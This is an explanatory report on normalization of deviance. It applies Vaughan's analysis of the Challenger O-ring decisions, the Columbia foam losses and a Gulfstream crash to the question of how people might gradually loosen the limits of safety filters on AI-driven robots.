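# Normalization of deviance and the gradual loosening of safety limits in robots

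## What are a safety margin, a robot safety filter and normalization of deviance?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its original standard because they have not yet led to disaster. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book examines how NASA kept launching space shuttles despite repeated damage to their booster seals, until Challenger broke apart in January 1986 with seven people aboard. Writers on aviation and medicine have since adopted the term.

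Normalization of deviance may apply to robots too. Developers now let large AI models choose what a robot does, and many add a simpler layer of software underneath to keep the robot within set limits on speed, force and distance from people. Somebody has the authority to change those limits. The protection lost by loosening them depends on why they were stricter than the job seemed to need, which is an old question in engineering.

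### Why engineers leave a margin

Nobody knows exactly how much weight a bridge will have to carry or how strong its steel is. Hansson, in *Safety Factors*, lists five things that extra strength protects against: loads higher than the designer foresaw, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error in the design or calculations. Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, but they can't sample a failure mechanism that nobody has discovered. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, calls this kind of ignorance "uncertainty", a term from decision theory that covers unknown probabilities and even cases where nobody can list the possible outcomes.

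A safety margin is the distance between the limit set by a system's rules and the point at which harm occurs. A safety factor expresses spare capacity as a ratio, usually the greatest load a structure can bear divided by the load it does bear. A cable that breaks at 5,000 tons and carries 1,000 has a safety factor of 5 and a margin of 4,000 tons. If the load doubles, the factor halves to 2.5, but the margin shrinks by only a quarter, to 3,000 tons.

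The Brooklyn Bridge shows what such a reserve is for. In 1878 its chief engineer, Washington Roebling, found that the wire supplier, J. Lloyd Haigh, had been sending rejected wire to the bridge with the paperwork for wire that had passed inspection. According to *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016), Roebling estimated that as much as 221 tons of bad wire had gone into the cables, out of about 3,400 tons specified, and that this still left a safety factor of five. He added 150 wires to the 5,282 planned for each cable and made Haigh supply them free. An article on the bridge in the magazine STRUCTURE gives the cables a safety factor of 6 and the stone towers only 2½. The reserve compensated for a fraud that no load calculation would have included, and nobody walking across the bridge could have noticed that part of the reserve was gone.

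A robot's safety margin depends on a limit, which is a set value such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or a minimum distance from a person. For example, an arm might need 30 centimetres to stop, and its controller might start braking when the arm is 50 centimetres from a person standing nearby. The limit is 50 centimetres, and the margin is the 20 centimetres left once the arm has stopped. An engineer who resets the limit to 40 centimetres cuts the margin in half. As long as the arm still stops in 30 centimetres, the robot looks as safe as before and gets a little more work done. An authorized change that reduces the margin is a loosening.

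Loosening a safety margin can be quite reasonable. Keeping a reserve means spending more money or giving up speed or usefulness. In an example Hansson borrows from forestry, a tree with a thick trunk survives storms better but may lose the competition for light to slimmer, taller neighbours. It is always worth asking whether a margin is larger than it needs to be, but it is hard to decide what counts as an answer.

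### From the planner to the motors

The planner is the high-level system that decides what the robot should do. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a current example, a model that takes in video, audio and text, works out the steps of a task and calls lower-level control software as tools. One such tool is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. However these systems are arranged, they produce a stream of commands for the motors.

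A safety filter sits between that stream and the motors. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define it as an automatic process that monitors a robot while it runs and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. They describe a monitor that tests each proposed command, a fallback manoeuvre known to keep the robot safe, and an intervention scheme that changes or overrides the command.

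Suppose a delivery cart is rolling towards a wall. At each control cycle, the planner proposes a speed, and the monitor calculates whether the cart would still have room to brake after carrying out that command. If so, the filter passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it brakes the cart or reduces the proposed speed until the cart would have room to brake. The monitor looks ahead because a robot can be unsafe well before it touches anything. In Hsu and colleagues' example, a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it is already unsafe.

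Safety filters differ in how abruptly they intervene. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compare two kinds in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. One switches control to the fallback at the edge of the safe region, which can make the robot jerk back and forth there. The other computes the command closest to the planner's that still satisfies the safety condition. Both kinds need the authority to intervene. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has that authority.

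A safety filter matters most when nobody can predict what the planner will do. If a welding robot repeats one programmed motion, engineers can check that motion before they switch the robot on. But a learned planner produces motions that nobody has reviewed, and Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, note that it fails without warning because it issues bad commands in the same way as good ones. They trained a simulated race car on tracks with gentle left-hand bends, then put it on tracks with sharp corners, some of them to the right. Without a filter, it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With a filter, it crashed in none, as long as the tyres gripped as the filter's designers had assumed. The guarantee of safety holds however poor the planner is, but only if the filter's assumptions about grip, braking and sensors are correct.

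Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a layered approach to safety for its on-device robot model, with low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. Its models can also detect people entering the work area and are meant to stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". For robots that press, push and grip, the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) concludes that giving a model rules in language is not enough for physical safety, and that a certified low-level shield is still what limits the forces.

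### Real catches and needless interventions

An intervention is any occasion on which the filter changes or blocks a command. Some interventions are real catches, meaning that the robot would otherwise have caused harm. Others are needless because the motion would have been harmless. Safety engineers use the term demand for an event in which the filter must act to prevent harm, whether or not it succeeds. Needless interventions are not demands, so a filter can intervene often without facing any. The filter's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to prevent the harm when a demand occurs.

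Even a carefully designed safety filter sometimes intervenes needlessly. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in principle, one that overrides only those commands that would take the robot out of the region where safety is still possible, but add that nobody can feasibly compute it for most robots of practical interest. The exact numerical method works only up to about six continuous variables, and an arm with seven joints needs fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint. Designers therefore settle for a smaller region that they can verify, and the filter blocks some safe motions as a result. Many filters also guard against the worst case within some bound, such as the strongest gust or the most slippery floor. If the gust does not come, the intervention was needless in hindsight, even though it was correct given what anyone could have known at the time.

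Telling a real catch from a needless stop afterwards requires knowing what would have happened without the filter. Suppose the arm halts 40 centimetres from a technician. The log records the planner's command and the filter's correction, but not what would have happened if the command had gone through. The technician might have stepped back or leaned in, or the planner might have corrected itself a cycle later. An analyst can simulate this only by assuming how the technician and the planner would have behaved, which is the very thing in doubt. Only a failure is unmistakable from its outcome, because a real catch and a needless stop both end with an unhurt technician and a delayed task.

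In the second half of the race-car experiment, Borquez and Fisac compared a strict safety filter with a permissive one. On normal asphalt, the car completed all 60 laps with either filter, averaging 31.4 seconds with the strict one and 30.4 with the permissive one. The extra strictness added a second per lap and prevented no crashes. They then made the track slippery without adjusting either filter. With the permissive filter, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps and ran out of time in two more, while with the strict filter it completed all 60. The extra strictness helped only on the slippery track, so no number of laps on normal asphalt would have revealed its benefit. These are preliminary results from a simulator, and the sizes of the differences will not carry over to other robots.

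### What Vaughan meant

Vaughan developed the concept of normalization of deviance after finding that her initial view of the Challenger accident was wrong. She had chosen it as a case of organizational misconduct because the presidential commission that investigated it had reported violations of NASA's rules. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that more than a year into the work, she examined the three most controversial violations closely and found that the actions had complied with the rules. Commission members had, for example, misunderstood the word "waived". They were angry that a manager had "waived" a formal launch constraint before one flight after another, because they thought this meant he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed and recorded exception, granted if the analysis from an extra engineering review supported it. Vaughan concluded that the case as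 a whole was "mistake, not misconduct".

Vaughan found a repeated sequence in the files. After a flight, engineers noticed damage that the design did not allow for and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next flight returned safely, and their decision became the precedent for the next decision. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that "no obvious failure" is enough to set a precedent. Newcomers who object may learn the reasoning behind the practice and go along with it.

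Vaughan writes that NASA's staff followed every rule and were convinced, partly for that reason, that they had done everything possible for the safety of the mission. "Deviance" is an outsider's description of how far practice had moved from the original standard, while the insiders compared each decision with the one before. A manager who knowingly orders a launch that breaks the rules is not a case of normalization of deviance, and a company would need different remedies for that.

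Popular usage of the term is looser. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes deviations from norms that become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. That description could also cover a factory worker who tapes down the switch on a guard door so that the machine runs with the door open. Such habits do spread through workplaces, but the worker has no authority over the guard and usually knows that he is breaking a rule. This report is concerned with loosening by people who are entitled to change a limit, such as an engineer who lowers a robot's minimum distance from 50 centimetres to 40 with a test report and a colleague's signature. A tamper-proof switch would stop the worker but would not prevent this kind of authorized change.

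Drift is a broader term than normalization of deviance. It covers any movement of actual practice towards the edge of safe operation through many small changes, and it can happen without any decision about the standard. The safety margin shrinks when a warehouse fills up with temporary staff, brakes wear or a robot tested in a quiet aisle is moved to a busy one, even if every limit in the software stays the same. In normalization of deviance, people notice a departure from the standard, assess it and accept it, so there are moments when they could have refused. Those moments leave records, such as the NASA documents from which Vaughan reconstructed the agency's decisions.

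A company with a large fleet of filtered robots will record thousands of interventions. Each causes a small delay, and few can be shown to have prevented harm. If a filter mostly stops motions that would have hurt nobody, the people responsible for its limits may conclude that the limits are too strict. Vaughan found that NASA came to treat an anomaly that recurred often enough as a sign that the machine was operating as predicted. *Factors of safety* (2025), a blog post on engineering design, describes how years without a failure are a good argument for keeping the current safety factor, but also lead people to think they could reduce it a little. Better planners will give people another argument for reducing it. Hansson drew the opposite lesson from the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify cutting back on lifeboats.

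## How did NASA come to accept damaged O-rings?

The space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters. Each was a stack of steel cylinders, and the joints between them had to contain burning gas under high pressure. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

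*An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), traces how the standard for these rings changed. At first, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rubber. Putty was meant to hold back the flame, and the air trapped behind it would push the nearer ring, called the primary, into the gap to seal it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was meant to take over. By January 1986, NASA was launching shuttles expecting that gas might burn the primary ring, and its own classification no longer treated the secondary ring as a dependable backup.

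### A joint that opened under pressure

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the pressure bent the two walls of the joint apart by as much as 0.052 inch, widening the gap that the O-rings had to seal. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would press the walls together.

Thiokol's engineers doubted that the gap in the joint would cause much trouble and planned no further tests of it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In October 1977 he reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The Commission found no reply to either. In February 1979 Ray took the measurements to a company that made O-rings. Its staff told him that the gap was larger than any they had seen and that he should consider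 a different type of seal. Thiokol kept the design. No shuttle had flown yet, so the joint was first accepted without any record of safe flights.

NASA classified parts by the consequences of their failure. A part whose failure could destroy the shuttle was rated Criticality 1R if it had a backup and Criticality 1 if it did not. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, although the engineers who wrote the entry added that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would still seal after the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not rely on the secondary ring, and on 17 December they moved the joint to Criticality 1.

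With only one dependable seal, the joint now broke a shuttle program rule that systems of this kind had to be able to suffer a failure and still end the mission safely. NASA waived the requirement in March 1983. The written case for keeping the joint cited the Titan, an older rocket that had flown successfully with a single O-ring in each joint. However, the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas pressure off its O-ring, while the shuttle's had only putty in front of it. L. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters a week before the next launch, told the Commission that the booster had seemed one of the least worrisome parts of the program.

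The new classification accurately described a smaller safety margin, but many managers did not fully accept it. Glynn Lunney, who approved the waiver in Houston, testified that he had still expected both seals to work except when manufacturing tolerances combined badly. People at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing the old "1R" classification in documents about O-ring damage long after the change.

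### How much erosion was acceptable?

On the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. The ring was in a field joint, one of the joints between cylinders that workers assembled at the launch site. No field joint on a recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion of a primary ring. By the original standard, any erosion meant the joint was not working as designed. Yet nobody raised the erosion at the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

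After flight 41-B in February 1984, engineers found erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It had calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inch at most. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, at least twice the pressure in a firing motor. Marshall concluded that the erosion was no reason to delay future launches, and headquarters approved the next mission, accepting that gas might burn the rings again.

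NASA had replaced a standard of no erosion with a standard of no more erosion than a ring could survive. The laboratory test left a wide margin for pressure but a small one for erosion depth. A ring still sealed in the test with 0.095 inch of erosion, which was only 0.005 inch, or about 5 percent, more than the calculated maximum of 0.090 inch. That calculation had not yet been checked against a ring that failed to seal.

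The jets formed because hot gas passed through holes in the putty, and NASA's own leak test made some of those holes. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back by itself and hide a faulty ring, so Thiokol recommended a higher pressure, and NASA accepted it. The higher pressure broke through the putty and tested the ring properly, but it also left holes that concentrated the hot gas at ignition.

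For the nozzle joints, the leak-check pressure rose from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 in late 1983 and to 200 during 1985. The share of flights with damage or signs of hot gas at a nozzle ring rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. These percentages come from very few flights; the last is seven out of eight in the Commission's table. Thiokol had also switched to another manufacturer's putty in 1983, so the leak check may not explain the whole increase. But Brian Russell of Thiokol and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, testified that they knew the check could make holes in the putty. The check was sensible, since it is better to have an eroded ring that seals than an intact one that doesn't, but erosion had become an expected by-product of a safety test, which made it harder to see as a warning.

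### The ring that never sealed

Flight 51-C lifted off in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then. Gas blew soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who examined the joints, found the grease between the rings black as coal. He explained that gas blowing past a ring was worse than a jet of gas striking one that had already sealed. Gas flowing around a ring that is still moving into place removes rubber much faster, and the ring may erode away before it can seal.

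Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely, that the next flight could behave in the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Two weeks later, an 18-page analysis was cut to one page for the review at headquarters. That page called the risk acceptable because the exposure was short and the joint had redundancy, although NASA had officially stopped claiming that redundancy in December 1982. It also cited the previous year's review for flight 41-C, but left out the temperature.

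In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch but had held. Mulloy told the Commission that the maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed. Gas that gets past an unsealed ring has more space to fill, so it flows for longer and removes more rubber. Thiokol had calculated how much rubber a working seal could lose, and managers had been treating the result as the worst that could happen. A newer version of the model had lowered the maximum to 0.070 inch. At the headquarters review in July, nobody mentioned how far the damage had exceeded the model's maximum.

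Marshall placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under its rules, the constraint was supposed to remain until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to believe it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's last mission. By his account, a constraint required someone to present the latest observations at each review and show that they were within NASA's experience. The reason for flying again was that the failed ring had probably been faulty from the start, that putty had hidden the fault during a leak check at 100 pounds, and that a check at 200 would expose any similar ring.

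Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the constraint did not cover the field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. She said that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had been wrong, the similar analysis of the field joint was at least suspect. Mulloy answered that technicians already checked the field joints at 200 pounds.

Managers at Thiokol and Marshall knew the seals had a problem, but they accepted erosion one flight at a time while they looked for a cure. In August 1985 Thiokol sent NASA 43 ideas for redesigning the field joint. That month, the managers told headquarters that the joint's lack of a good secondary seal was the most critical problem, but that it was safe to continue flying. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system. Russell, who made the request, testified that somebody had asked him to. Staff marked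 the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it the constraint did not appear as an open item when NASA reviewed Challenger's flight.

### How each decision became the next standard

In NASA's files, Vaughan found a cycle in which a sign of danger was officially acknowledged, reviewed and accepted, and then the next launch went ahead. The erosion on flight 41-B fits this cycle well. Thiokol filed its problem report, the engineers compared 0.090 inch with 0.095, headquarters accepted the result in March 1984, and the shuttle flew in April. When soot appeared on 51-C, reviewers started from that decision, as the citation on their one-page chart shows, and asked whether the new damage was consistent with the old. To reject the new damage, they would have had to explain why they had accepted the erosion on 41-B.

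Robert Hotz, one of the commissioners, suggested to Mulloy that NASA had first expected no erosion, then set a limit, and then loosened its criteria for flight as it saw more damage. Mulloy agreed that this had happened after the primary ring failed to seal.

Vaughan explains why insiders didn't notice how far the standard for acceptable damage had shifted. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. For example, two flights in late 1984 had no O-ring damage, just before the bad one, 51-C, in January 1985. Other signals were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol attributed the soot on 51-C partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history.

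The cycle fits less well at the start and end of this history. The readiness reviews did not cover the erosion on STS-2, so it never went through the official steps. After 51-B, Mulloy and his colleagues found a special cause for the 0.171 inch of erosion in one ring and kept the old reasoning for all the others. Nobody declared that depth acceptable. Explaining away an exception differs from raising a limit, but it still allowed the shuttle to fly again with a joint that had just done something the analysis ruled out.

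### Feynman's objection to the "safety factor of three"

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers reasoned that a primary ring could erode three times as deeply as in the previous worst case and still seal. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman objected to calling this a safety factor. He gave the example of a bridge designed to bear three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge still stands but has no safety factor, because the beam was never meant to crack under that load.

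NASA's figure compared the cut that a ring had survived in a laboratory with the damage that gas had done in flight, whereas a safety factor compares two loads. It therefore measured how far a malfunction had already progressed. This was relevant to the next flight only if engineers understood what had stopped the malfunction from going further, and Feynman argued that they did not. The strength of each gas jet depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. The formula for erosion came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and some measurements were twice or half the curve's value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising for that reason alone. The soot also showed that a ring could fail without eroding all the way through.

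Even the arithmetic behind the safety factor of three was shaky. Rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch cut away, and the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inch, a ratio of 2.4. Mulloy told the Commission "two and a half". According to Feynman, the figure of three came from flight 51-C, where erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. None of these ratios included the nozzle ring from 51-B, which had lost more rubber than the deepest cut in the tests.

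Feynman found a similar loosening in the shuttle's main engines, which involved different parts and many different people. NASA's original rule let an engine fly for half the time that two sample engines had run without failure, and it later applied this rule to separate components. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds rather than half that. Engineers defended the limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds, more than twice as long, without a crack. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, NASA stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade. Feynman conceded that this might be safe if cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew this well enough. The engine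 case followed the same sequence without ending in disaster, so hindsight is less likely to distort our view of it.

Feynman compared the reasoning about O-rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced those involved that it was safe to fly. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Vaughan is describing what people believed and Feynman is judging whether the evidence supported it. Feynman also thought the officials had fooled themselves, which is compatible with sincere belief.

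### Was it a failure of communication?

The Commission gave most weight to managers who did not pass on what they knew. In another chapter of its report, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, it found that neither Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, nor Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, had known about the launch constraint or its waivers. No one had told them that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, either. The Commission criticized Marshall's managers for tending to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, calls this the "bad communication" thesis and says it has dominated discussion of the accident.

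Vaughan thinks the Commission blamed individuals for something the organization's structure produced. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for how a hierarchy can obscure the seriousness of a problem even when nobody is hiding anything. Senior reviewers depended on the project's engineers for information and received a summary concluding that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan also points to a "culture of production", in which meeting the schedule was part of doing the job well. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not to study thoroughly an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. After the accident, NASA transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early. Vaughan argues that this left the deeper causes in place and that they contributed to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

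The August 1985 briefing supports Vaughan's account. Headquarters heard a full history of the erosion, and the Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The flights still continued. But Vaughan goes too far when she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, wrote after the accident of a "secret seal" that nobody he knew had known about. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the joint had no backup. That is easy to say in hindsight, but documents from 1985 confirm that the warning about temperature was left out as information moved up the hierarchy.

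Vaughan's account better explains why the managers and engineers at Marshall and Thiokol who had seen nearly all the evidence kept approving flights for four years. Poor communication can't explain those approvals, although fixing it might well have stopped the launch.

### The engineers who objected

Vaughan's account has the most trouble explaining the strong objections that some insiders raised before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that it had been a mistake "to fly without fear of failure". He warned that if a field joint behaved like the nozzle joint on 51-B, the result could be a catastrophe with loss of life.

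On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers argued by telephone that cold rubber would seal more slowly. Boisjoly, in testimony to the Commission, compared this to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Lund recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the temperature of flight 51-C. Someone pointed out that soot had also blown past a ring on a launch at 75°F. When the listeners asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

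Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would not work. Nobody could prove that, since cold rings had sealed before. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F.

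Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* reports that groupthink was the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book appeared. Groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress its doubts, does not easily explain an argument that lasted more than two hours. Normalization of deviance can occur even when people voice their doubts. On Vaughan's reading, the objections failed because participants applied their usual standards of proof. Her later work describes NASA's readiness reviews as formal and adversarial, and Hardy testified that the discussion was not unusual for such a review. But according to Aerossurance, Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, and it supported the recommendation with the same data it had used to justify earlier flights. The habit of challenging every claim usually made launches harder to approve, but in this case it made the launch harder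 to stop. The managers had also compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which concealed the pattern that Boisjoly was trying to describe.

The engineers' proposed limit of 53°F is the best support for this reading. They chose it because it was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had launched and returned safely. That flight also had the most alarming soot. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within NASA's previous experience. Even the people who wanted to stop the launch judged the danger by comparison with the last accepted case, which made their limit look arbitrary.

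Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, relied on a written limit instead of a precedent. He could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, because he understood that the booster was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, since so large a mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold. Mulloy's interpretation prevailed, although it meant that almost no cold night could violate the limit.

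Normalization explains why eroded rings no longer counted as a reason to stop that evening, and why the engineers had so little to set against the precedent, but not why Thiokol's managers overrode them within half an hour. The Commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer. This motive is closer to what Vaughan calls the culture of production. In the ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), she names that culture, the belief in acceptable risk and the engineers' professional training as joint causes of the mistake.

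Not everyone shared the belief. A passenger recalled that Robert Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who had raised the alarm about the forecast, beat his hands on the dashboard on the drive to work and said Challenger would blow up (Michigan Public, 2026). The month before, Ebeling had told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said he had, but not to the right people.

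## Has the same process been found elsewhere, and how strong is the evidence?

Writers on safety have reported the process Vaughan described at NASA in hospitals, refineries, railways and cockpits, and lately in AI companies. Her own account rests on one accident at one agency, so by itself it might apply to little beyond NASA in the 1980s. Much of the later evidence comes from organizations that investigators examined only because something had gone badly wrong, which limits what it can prove.

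### Columbia's foam

NASA covered the space shuttle's external tank in insulating foam because the fuel inside was so cold that ice would have formed on bare metal, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The original specification allowed no debris to come off the critical zone of the tank during launch, apart from material lost to normal heating. NASA had good reason to be strict, because the orbiter's heat shield only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), a lightly pressed thumbnail would mark parts of the shield.

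Foam came off anyway, and cameras recorded the loss on 65 of the 79 missions that produced images. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known this would happen.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a thick wedge that workers shaped by hand where the orbiter joined the tank. In June 1983 a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches broke away. NASA classed the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the tiles, but there is no record that anyone corrected the cause. A loss in 1992 caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One office closed it as an "accepted flight risk" and another as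 "not considered a flight or safety issue". Only the first office acknowledged that foam could endanger the shuttle, but both decisions let the next flight go ahead. By 1993, reviewers were closing foam anomalies as "in-family", NASA's term for a problem within its experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares that experience to an elastic waistband, which stretched to fit larger and larger departures from the design.

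In October 2002 a piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters. The group that analysed launch photographs recommended classifying this as another In-Flight Anomaly. Managers instead assigned an "action", a lower status that didn't require them to resolve the problem before the next launch, and they let the deadline move to after the next two missions. At the review for the first of those missions, the tank's project manager reported on a slide that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant foam loss from a bipod ramp.

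NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no more foam would come off that area. It had counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, and had pooled the left ramp with the right one, which had never been seen to lose foam. One loss in 61 flights is 1.6 percent, and counting two ramps per flight halves that to 0.8 percent. After the accident, the Board had NASA review its images, and NASA found two losses that nobody had noticed. That brought the total to seven, including Columbia's, on the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent.

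About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, foam from the left bipod ramp broke a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Managers knew of the strike by the second day, but they declined to have the crew inspect the wing or to request images of the shuttle in orbit. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way back through the atmosphere, and its crew of seven died. NASA had reacted differently in December 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. On the second day of that flight, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The missing tile had covered a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later said the heat might have burned through without that plate.

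Columbia fits Vaughan's account closely but gives it little independent support, because the same agency was flying the same vehicle under the same kind of review, and the Board used Vaughan's term as a heading when it compared the two accidents. The histories also differ in some ways. NASA loosened its response to foam loss, from an anomaly it had to close before launching to an action it could postpone, but the pieces of foam did not grow steadily larger. The Board also found no series of memos raising concerns like those the booster engineers had written before Challenger. NASA had expected some tile damage before the shuttle ever flew and had budgeted for repairs, so foam damage could seem routine. But past tile damage was poor evidence about the front edge of a wing, and NASA had never tested what foam from the bipod ramp would do to that part.

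### Skipped checks on a business jet

The Gulfstream G-IV, a business jet, has a gust lock that holds its control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them while the jet is parked. Pilots are supposed to release the lock when they start the engines, and then to move the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would reveal a lock that is still on. On 31 May 2014, at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, two experienced pilots did neither. The jet ran off the end of the runway and burned, and all seven people aboard died.

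The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also had data from 175 earlier takeoffs, stored on a recorder on the jet. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) reported that the pilots had skipped the complete check before 98 percent of them. For a check to count as complete, the elevator, ailerons and rudder each only had to move from stop to stop at some point between power-up and takeoff, according to AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015).

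The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks by takeoff number. The pilots made two complete checks and 16 partial ones in 176 takeoffs, including the last. They checked at least one control on eight of the first 14 takeoffs, six of the next 94, and four of the final 68. The checks became rare early in the recording and then stayed at about one takeoff in 16. If the pilots were flying together before the recording began, they may have lost the habit even earlier. Either way, the data do not show the long series of small steps that NASA took with the O-rings.

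Each time the pilots skipped the check and took off normally, the lock was already off, so their record of safe departures didn't show what would happen when they forgot it. A mechanical interlock was supposed to protect them in that event by keeping the throttle levers from moving past 6 degrees, but investigators found that the levers on nine other G-IVs could move three to four times that far. Gulfstream had relied on engineering drawings, without a functional test, to show that the interlock met the regulations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not noticed the fault. The interlock had been defective all along, and flights with the lock off could never have exposed the defect.

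The NTSB calls the pilots' conduct "intentional, habitual noncompliance". They had no authority to drop the check, so Bedford is a case of rule-breaking, whereas Vaughan found that NASA's managers had not broken the rules. Bedford therefore bears only indirectly on authorized loosening, as a measured example of people giving up a precaution while nothing happened to remind them of its purpose.

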